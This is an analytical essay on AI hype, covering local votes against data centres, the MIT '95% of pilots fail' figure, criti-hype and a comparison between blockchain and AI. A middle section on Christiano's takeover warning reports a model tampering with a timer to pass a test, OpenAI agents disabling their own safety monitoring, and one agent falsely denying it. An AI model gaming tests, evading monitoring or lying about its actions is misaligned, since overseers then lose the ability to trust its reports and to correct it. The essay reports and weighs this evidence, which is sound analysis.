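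Many of the results were lopsided. The VW Independent's *Data centers go 0-for-21 on the ballot* (2026) reports that about 80% of voters in Wilmington, Ohio, refused to rezone four sites for data centres. In the Ohio village of Perry, it reports, more than 87% wanted developers who accept tax incentives to provide financial guarantees. North Berwick, Maine, approved a permanent ban with 78% of the vote, and another seven Maine towns approved temporary bans, according to The Maine Monitor's *8 more Maine towns adopt data center bans in lopsided elections*. Ballotpedia counted fewer, so its total of 41 is probably incomplete. Wiscasset passed its moratorium by 1,363 votes to 712, according to Boothbay Register's *Wiscasset voting* (2026).

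*Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that 77% of voters across all the contests opposed data centres. These places are not a random sample, because residents' petitions put more than half of the measures on the ballot, and people organise petitions where opposition is already strong. Nine of the 41 measures were also non-binding. But Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports a similar figure nationally. In a March 2026 survey, 71% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area, while only 53% opposed a nuclear power plant.

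Opponents objected mainly to data centres' use of resources and effects on local people, rather than to AI or the hype around it. When Gallup asked them in April to explain their position in their own words, half mentioned data centres' use of resources, especially water and energy. About one in five mentioned the local quality of life, and a similar share mentioned economic costs such as higher bills. Only a minority mentioned concerns about AI itself. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* found that opponents' most common words were "water", "resources" and "environment". Jamil Davis, who organised voters in northern Florida, told Mahoney that people almost always brought up utility bills and data centres.

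Voters had some reason to worry about electricity prices. PJM, which runs the power grid in Ohio and all or part of a dozen other states, pays power plants in advance to be available. These payments rose from $2.2 billion for the year starting in June 2024 to $14.7 billion for the next, and PJM's independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the total to existing and expected data centres. Hype could directly raise household bills, because if developers exaggerate how much power they will need, households may pay for power plants to serve data centres that nobody builds.

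Local costs can't explain every vote, though. *Why this conservative Maine town is trying to ban data centers* (O'Connor, 2026) describes how Dover-Foxcroft considered a six-month ban although a data centre was unlikely to come there. Residents of such a town may be taking a precaution or registering a general objection to AI companies, and the vote totals can't be used to distinguish these motives.

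### The claim that 95% of AI pilots fail

Claims that AI does not work can also spread on weak evidence. In August 2025, news outlets reported that 95% of companies' AI pilots were failing. Technology shares fell that week, and commentators thought this was partly because of the figure. It came from *The GenAI Divide* (2025), by researchers at NANDA, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) project that develops technology for networks of AI agents. They wrote that 95% of organisations were getting "zero return" from generative AI.

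The researchers reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects, interviewed people at 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior managers at four industry conferences. They did not draw a random sample or examine companies' accounts. They called their figures "directionally accurate" and said that organisations might define success differently.

The 95% concerned tools that companies had built or bought for a particular task, and it did not mean that 95% of pilots had failed. According to the report, 60% of organisations had looked into such tools, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had put a tool into successful use. The other 95% therefore break down like this:

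- 40% had never looked into these tools.
- 40% had looked into them but not run a pilot.
- 15% had run a pilot without reaching successful use.

On these figures, a quarter of the organisations that ran a pilot succeeded (5 ÷ 20). According to the report, about 40% of organisations successfully used general chatbots such as ChatGPT, but few headlines mentioned this.

Even the 5% is very uncertain. If it came from the 52 organisations in the interviews, it represents two or three of them. If those organisations were a random sample, three successes would mean the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 16%. The criterion for success was also strict, since a tool had to have a marked or lasting effect on productivity or profit. A company that had not measured any effect counted as having none, even if its staff were saving time. The report found that employees at over 90% of the companies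 regularly used their own AI tools for work.

The researchers weren't neutral about the remedy either. They blamed the failures on tools that don't remember or learn, and recommended AI agents of the kind their project helps to connect. Sceptics used the report against AI, but it also promoted a newer version of AI.

An optimistic figure from the same autumn is not much more reliable. *Accountable Acceleration* (2025), a Wharton School study, reported that about three quarters of some 800 business leaders saw a positive return on generative AI, but many of them had probably approved the spending they were judging. The two studies used different samples and definitions, so their numbers don't necessarily conflict, and neither measured profits directly. Many companies probably did struggle to benefit from AI in 2025, but the MIT report can't show how many.

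### Are warnings of danger a form of promotion?

Some critics think that people who warn about powerful AI are helping to sell it. In a 2021 essay, *You're Doing It Wrong*, the historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined "criti-hype" for criticism that depends on hype and adds to it. The critic accepts a company's claims about what its product can do, but says the result will be terrible instead of wonderful. One of Vinsel's examples is the argument that social media companies can control people's behaviour. It relies heavily on the companies' boasts to advertisers, although the evidence that online advertisements work so well is weak. Vinsel adds that academics have an incentive to write criti-hype, because it is easier to get money to study the ethics of a revolution than of an ordinary product. Marc Audétat makes a similar point about pessimistic stories.

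The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna apply the argument to AI in *The AI Con* (2025). They see people who predict that AI will save humanity and people who fear that it will destroy humanity as two sides of the same movement. They argue that both groups present AI as inevitable and nearly all-powerful, which benefits the companies that sell it and distracts from present harms such as surveillance, biased decisions and poorly paid work.

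AI companies have gained attention by warning about the risks of AI. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its GPT-2 model, citing the risk of misuse, and many newspapers described the model as too dangerous to release. OpenAI released the full version that November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. An investor could easily take such a statement as a sign that the companies' products would become very powerful.

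If the warnings were meant as advertising to the public, however, they have worked badly. The share of Americans who are more excited than concerned about AI has halved since 2021, and most think it is advancing too quickly. Experiments also suggest that warnings about distant dangers do not distract people from present ones. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms*, showed headlines to 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about it but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern. The experiments could not show whether politicians or journalists, who have limited time, are more easily distracted.

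Many of the people who warn about AI don't sell it. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers, and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, runs a non-profit that works on safer AI. They may have other motives, since non-profits need donors and frightening predictions attract an audience. Experts can also be wrong, as Hinton was in his forecast about radiologists. A speaker's interests are a reason to check a warning more carefully, but they don't determine whether it is true.

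A recent warning can be checked in this way. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on people's feedback, said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to *'Sock puppets'* (Forbes Australia, 2026). His argument starts from the way companies train models by rewarding high scores, which a model can sometimes get by fooling the grader instead of doing the task. Training then reinforces the cheating along with the useful skills.

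There is good evidence that AI models sometimes cheat on tests. In June 2025 METR, a non-profit that measures how long a task AI can complete, reported that OpenAI's o3 model had tampered with tests. When METR asked it to make a program faster, for instance, the model altered the timer. But a takeover requires much more. Models would also have to spend long periods pursuing aims that conflict with people's wishes, hide this from their developers, and have enough ability and access to computers to resist attempts to stop them.

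In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). One agent then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI said this might be harmless over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation. The incident shows that monitoring can fail in practice, but not that the agents were seeking power.

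However, making models more capable does not seem to make cheating unavoidable. The security company Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026) reports how often agents cheated in 25 test scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest models, cheated in 0.8% of runs, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%. A low rate is reassuring only if models behave the same way when nobody is testing them.

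Waiting until late 2029 would be a poor way to judge Christiano's warning, because evidence from a takeover would come too late to be useful, and three years without one would be only weak evidence against the warning. "High risk" has no number attached, but suppose someone thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 30% or 1%. If three years pass without a takeover, the probability that the higher estimate was right falls only from 50% to 41% (0.35 ÷ 0.845).

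Evidence before then can be more informative. The warning would become more credible if cheating increased with ability, if models hid it from investigators who were looking for it, or if agents repeatedly interfered with monitoring after developers tried to fix the problem. It would become less credible if cheating stayed rare in both tests and real work, and if outside investigators could reliably find hidden aims that other researchers deliberately trained into a model.

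## How far does the comparison between blockchain and AI hold?

Several of AI's best-known critics had spent years writing about blockchain, and some of them thought AI was repeating the same pattern. They were right about much of the promotion and some of the promoters. They were less accurate when they used blockchain's history to predict AI's capabilities, because those depend on the technology and have little to do with who is selling it.

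### Arguments for the comparison

Lipnickas (2025), in *The AI hype is just like the blockchain frenzy*, an essay for The Conversation that Asia Times republished, compares how companies behaved. In the blockchain boom, Kodak's shares soared when it announced a vaguely described cryptocurrency. In 2023, shares in the media company BuzzFeed more than doubled after it said it would use AI to produce quizzes and other content, and it later closed its news division. Lipnickas, a lecturer in marketing, also writes that the payments company Klarna replaced 700 workers with a chatbot and had to rehire people when customers became less satisfied. (Klarna had claimed only that the chatbot did the work of 700 people.)

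Lipnickas blames inflated expectations, short-term thinking and poor implementation. Managers can make these mistakes with any technology, even a good one, and Lipnickas accepts that AI has "real, transformative potential".

Others point to the people involved. Amy Castor and David Gerard, journalists known for criticizing cryptocurrency, wrote that AI was "the same grift. And frequently the same grifters." Castor and Gerard (2023) noted that the venture firm Sequoia Capital, which had published a glowing profile of FTX's founder, had filled its home page with AI. Fortune's *Beware of crypto grifters looking to crash the AI party* (2023) warned of new tokens with "AI" or "GPT" in their names, and some already existed.

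The presence of such promoters is weak evidence about AI itself, because they would probably turn up whether it fades or lasts. Suppose they promote 90% of the technologies that fade and 80% of those that last. Someone who initially gave AI a 50% chance of fading should then raise that to only about 53% (0.9 ÷ 1.7).

Some critics extend the comparison to the technologies themselves. Tax Research UK's *Crypto or AI* (2025) calls both "built on fantasy", because AI doesn't think and cryptocurrency isn't money. The complaint about cryptocurrency is more serious, because someone who wants to spend it needs shops to treat it as money, whereas an AI user can benefit from a correct answer without deciding whether the model thinks.

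Customer spending is a better test. In *Blinded by the Hype*, published in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT, Vinsel and Funk put the market for AI at $17 billion and the market for blockchain at $1.9 billion. E-commerce had reached $446 billion by 2000, in 2020 dollars. They concluded that the economy was in an "unproductive bubble" that would leave less behind than the dotcom boom had.

AI has since done much better on this test. By November 2026, OpenAI alone was earning revenue at an annual rate of about $50 billion, nearly three times the 2022 figure for the whole market. The comparison with 2000 was also harsh, since that was the height of the dotcom boom, and the boom had paid for some of the spending. Revenue can also make a technology look more successful than it is. If stablecoin issuers earn 4% interest on $300 billion of reserves, they take in $12 billion a year, six times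 Vinsel and Funk's figure for blockchain, but that income depends mainly on interest rates.

Molly White, a software engineer who has documented cryptocurrency's failures for years, argues in her April 2024 essay *AI isn't useless. But is it worth it?* that blockchain and AI both do badly at much of what people try to do with them, and that much of what they do well may not be worth doing. For example, an email may be unnecessary if the sender uses AI to write it and the recipient uses AI to read it. But White considered AI more broadly useful than blockchain, having used it to proofread a newsletter and write a short program that worked without changes.

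Some of White's claims now look wrong. White thought that AI would not design a whole software project or come up with new ideas, and that nobody could build "a hundred-billion-dollar industry" on a tool with mostly mundane uses. OpenAI's revenue is now half that amount, though it still loses money, and Claude has helped Levent Alpöge prove the Riemann hypothesis. White's question about whether the benefits justify the costs is still open, because better AI-written reports are of little use if nobody reads them.

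In March 2026, the digital conference NEXT looked back at its own promotion of blockchain in *We were wrong about blockchain. We're making the same mistake with AI*. Its speakers had promised that blockchain would break up the big internet platforms and spread ownership more widely. Instead, the platforms grew stronger, and NEXT stopped writing about blockchain after 2022 without explaining why. It now sees a similar gap in AI, which promises expertise for everyone but which only a few companies can afford to build.

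NEXT also divides work into a "settlement layer" and a "judgement layer". Settlement follows fixed rules, such as selling a borrower's collateral when its price drops below a set level. Blockchain lending platforms do this well because all the information the program needs is already on the blockchain. Judgement includes deciding whether to make a loan, and blockchain never replaced the people who do that. NEXT predicts that AI will transform work with an objective standard of success, such as code that has to pass tests, but that people will keep making decisions such as hiring, because someone must answer for mistakes.

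The word "settlement" here covers very different kinds of work. A program that sells collateral applies a rule someone has already written, whereas Claude helped find a proof that nobody knew. A computer can check both results, but finding the proof was much harder than applying the rule.

The need for accountability also does not guarantee that a person really makes the decision. In *AI companies will fail. We can salvage something from the wreckage*, Gustafson discusses the writer Cory Doctorow's idea of a "reverse centaur", a worker who has to review a machine's output at impossible speed and takes the blame when it is wrong. A bank could keep its loan officers in this role while software made nearly all the decisions.

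### Arguments against it

Birchtree's *My "bicycle of the mind" moment with LLMs* describes how a blogger who had also mocked cryptocurrency came to a different view of AI after a day at work. The blogger had to make a video about an unfamiliar product on a tight deadline. One program transcribed a colleague's unscripted walkthrough, and a language model summarised and outlined it. The blogger still watched the recording and wrote the script, but finished sooner. None of this required anyone else to use the same tools, whereas someone who buys an NFT as an investment needs someone else to pay more for it.

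A technology can depend on other users and still be useful. A telephone is useless to its only owner, but once other people have one, the owner benefits from talking to them, whereas for many token buyers the main benefit came from selling. AI users do depend on investors, who have been covering part of the cost. If those investors stopped, some tools would become more expensive or disappear. Birchtree's transcription program, however, ran on the author's own computer, so it could keep working even if its developer went bankrupt.

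Surveys show that most people who bought cryptocurrency did so to hold it. The Federal Reserve's *Economic Well-Being of U.S. Households in 2025* (2026) reports that 9% of American adults bought cryptocurrency or held it as an investment that year, while 2% used it to buy something or make a payment, the same share as in 2021. An opinion piece in CoinDesk (2025) called this the "token-as-the-product" model and contrasted it with earning money from licences or use.

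AI companies mostly charge for output. Prof G Media, citing The Economist, says corporate spending on AI grew thirteenfold from 2025 to 2026. This spending shows that customers expect a benefit, but they may not get one. Disappointed customers can stop paying, and they have no token to sell to someone else. Even Gerard agreed with a forum commenter that AI companies, unlike bitcoin, can't survive just by persuading the next person to put in more money.

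People also started using AI before most businesses had a plan for it. Storm, in *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on Scaling AI*, expects the boom to end in an expensive crash, but reports that more than a million people signed up for ChatGPT within five days. Sign-ups to a free service may show only curiosity, so the hundreds of millions who kept using it every week are better evidence. With blockchain, many companies chose the technology before looking for a use. Mougayar (2023), in *A.I. exploded in popularity because it’s so easy to use*, told blockchain developers that the word "blockchain" makes people think of cryptocurrency prices, while AI makes them think of uses.

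Users can also test a model's work. Some clever friends of the programmer Thomas Ptacek consider AI "the next iteration of NFT mania". Ptacek replies, as quoted by Willison (2025) in *My AI Skeptic Friends Are All Nuts*, that programmers are responsible for the code they add to a project, as they always have been, even if a model wrote it. A model that is sometimes wrong can therefore still be useful if its user can recognise a bad answer. By contrast, testing TradeLens's software could not have shown whether rival shipping companies would join.

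The comparison fits some AI products. *Professor Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor Explain AI* (Spike, 2024) notes that Narayanan, a computer scientist, wrote *Bitcoin and Cryptocurrency Technologies* and co-wrote a book on AI "snake oil". In Semafor's *The Princeton researchers calling out AI snake oil*, Narayanan says that most AI that doesn't work at all is predictive AI, such as hiring tools that ask applicants whether they keep their desks clean. These tools may even be worse than blockchain tokens, which usually at least do what their code specifies. But MIT Sloan quotes Narayanan as calling generative AI useful to "basically every knowledge worker".

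Opponents of the comparison sometimes overstate how much the two industries differ. trainplace's *On the AI Future and the Crypto Future* (2026), an essay by an unnamed cryptocurrency worker, calls it "Obvious Nonsense" to say they are in similar situations, because AI had a breakthrough product and cryptocurrency never did. Having such a product is a good reason to expect people to keep using AI, but AI companies could still fail to earn enough to repay their investors.

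### What would a crash leave behind?

*What Kind of Bubble is AI?* (Doctorow, 2023) distinguishes bubbles that leave something useful behind from those that leave nothing. Doctorow recalls that the dotcom crash left cheap servers and offices, and above all many young people who had learned to program at investors' expense. Doctorow thinks cryptocurrency left little of use beyond a few programmers trained in Rust, a secure programming language. This overlooks stablecoins, but they were a small return on the money invested.

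Doctorow expected a crash to leave behind small AI models that run on ordinary computers and people who know how to work with large amounts of data. The largest models would survive only if customers paid enough to keep the servers running, and Doctorow doubted they would. In Doctorow's example, a radiologist should study each scan for as long as before and then check whether the AI agrees, which makes the work more accurate but also more expensive.

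Whether AI saves time depends on how long it takes to check the model's answers. Suppose a task takes a person time *T*, checking the answer takes *c*, and the answer is good enough with probability *p*. If the person does the task by hand whenever the answer fails, the average time with AI is *c* + (1 − *p*)*T*, so AI saves time only if *c* < *pT*. For a one-hour task that the model gets right 70% of the time, checking must take less than 42 minutes. If it takes 15 minutes, the average time falls to 33 minutes. If checking means doing the whole task again, as in Doctorow's radiology example, AI can't save time.

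Programming is often a use for AI that is both valuable and tolerant of mistakes, because running tests can be much faster than writing the code, and a mistake found in testing does little harm. Doctorow could not think of any use that met both conditions.

A rough calculation suggests that a crash could make existing models much cheaper to run until the chips wore out, although Doctorow also argued that electricity would make the largest ones expensive to run even if a new owner bought the servers for almost nothing. A chip that costs $40,000 to install and lasts five years costs $8,000 a year, before interest. If the chip and its cooling use 1.5 kilowatts around the clock at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs about $1,050 a year. Someone who bought the chip new for a tenth of the price would pay about $1,850 a year instead of $9,050, leaving aside staff and buildings. Training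 new models would be harder after a crash, because it takes a lot of money before any customer pays.

Customers may already be paying enough to keep today's data centres running. Warren and Gildea (2026), in *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI*, estimate that AI infrastructure revenue covers 143% of their yearly cost. If that revenue includes what AI companies pay for computing, some of it comes from investors rather than customers. Revenue would have to grow by 64% a year, to about 2.7 times its current level, to cover the cost of the data centres that companies have committed to for the next two years.

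Doctorow's broader record is mixed. In the 2023 essay, he also predicted that Uber would collapse like the office rental company WeWork. Vinsel and Funk had thought bankruptcy increasingly possible for companies like it. A commenter in the forum discussion *What kind of bubble is AI* pointed out that Uber was about to join the S&P 500. Uber made its first annual operating profit in 2023. Doctorow returned to AI in a 2026 book, *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI*. According to Salon (2026), he argues in it that people should demand a say over AI now, since it will outlast the bubble in some form.

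### Six points of comparison

The figures for everyday use come from Pew's 2026 surveys and count anyone who had ever tried the product.

| | Blockchain | AI |
|---|---|---|
| What buyers paid for | Mostly tokens they hoped would rise in price | Output, such as text and code |
| Measurable performance | Ethereum cut its electricity use by 99.99% | OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided |
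| Everyday use | 19% of US adults had used or invested in cryptocurrency | 44% of US adults had used ChatGPT |
| Source of funds | Mainly token buyers and venture investors | Technology companies' profits, share sales and growing debt |
| Who bears losses | Mainly token holders | Shareholders, lenders and perhaps electricity customers |
| What remains after a crash | Stablecoins, software and power connections | Probably trained models, skills, buildings and power connections |

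The sums of money involved in AI are also much larger. The financial historian Liaquat Ahamed, writing in Fortune (2026), puts expected spending on AI infrastructure at $800 billion to $1 trillion a year, or 2–3% of GDP. ICOs raised $19.7 billion in their biggest year, so AI companies are likely to spend at least forty times as much a year. Ahamed instead compares AI with the American railways.

### What blockchain's history can predict

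Blockchain's history is a good guide to AI where the same causes are at work. In *Ask Me Anything*, Bareis (2026) studied company websites, writing and interviews from well-known technology figures, and New York Times articles, and found that influential promoters and a media frenzy together drove the hype around chatbots. Promoters and the media can do the same for any exciting technology. In 2022, someone who had followed the blockchain boom could have correctly predicted that companies would rename themselves after AI, that some founders would make up AI products, and that some investors would overpay.

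Blockchain is less useful for estimating the chance of a crash, because it is only one case and people can choose another that suits their view. Critics often choose blockchain, while enthusiasts prefer electricity or the internet. Counting many booms reduces this problem. Gildea studied nearly 800 technologies over three centuries and found about 200 booms that required a lot of physical construction. Three in four ended in a bust, in which share prices fell by a median of 58% within three years of their peak.

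British bicycle makers had such a bust in the 1890s, and people kept riding bicycles. Krugman (2025), in *What history can teach us about AI frenzy*, likewise describes an earlier boom in which enthusiasts were right about the technology but shares in it lost most of their value. According to Warren and Gildea, AI resembles past busts in that investors can buy shares in companies devoted solely to the technology, and outside money, much of it debt, is paying for construction. But companies in those busts had built ahead of demand from paying customers, and Warren and Gildea think AI companies have not done so far. So a 75% chance of a bust is only a starting point for estimating the risk for AI.

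The comparison is a weaker guide to what AI will be able to do. In June 2025, Lipnickas wrote that the AI hype cycle appeared to be "tapering off", and The Conversation summed up the essay with the forecast that AI "will plateau just like other hyped-up technologies". The following month, AI models reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Lipnickas had cited the pattern of earlier booms but given no technical reason for a plateau. Castor and Gerard did give one, calling ChatGPT "a stupendously scaled-up autocomplete". That is a dismissive, though fair, description of how developers train a language model, but it doesn't establish a limit on what the model can learn. Tests of successive models are much better evidence of whether AI is reaching a plateau.

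An AI crash may do more damage than the cryptocurrency crash did. Cryptocurrencies lost about three quarters of their $3 trillion value in the year after November 2021. Two American banks with many cryptocurrency customers, Silvergate and Signature, closed in March 2023, but token holders bore most of the losses, and the US economy kept growing. Far more people own shares in AI companies, often through their pensions, and lenders have financed many of the data centres. New Left Review quotes a warning from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, that "hidden leverage may lead to credit market spillovers" if AI investment and share prices fall together.
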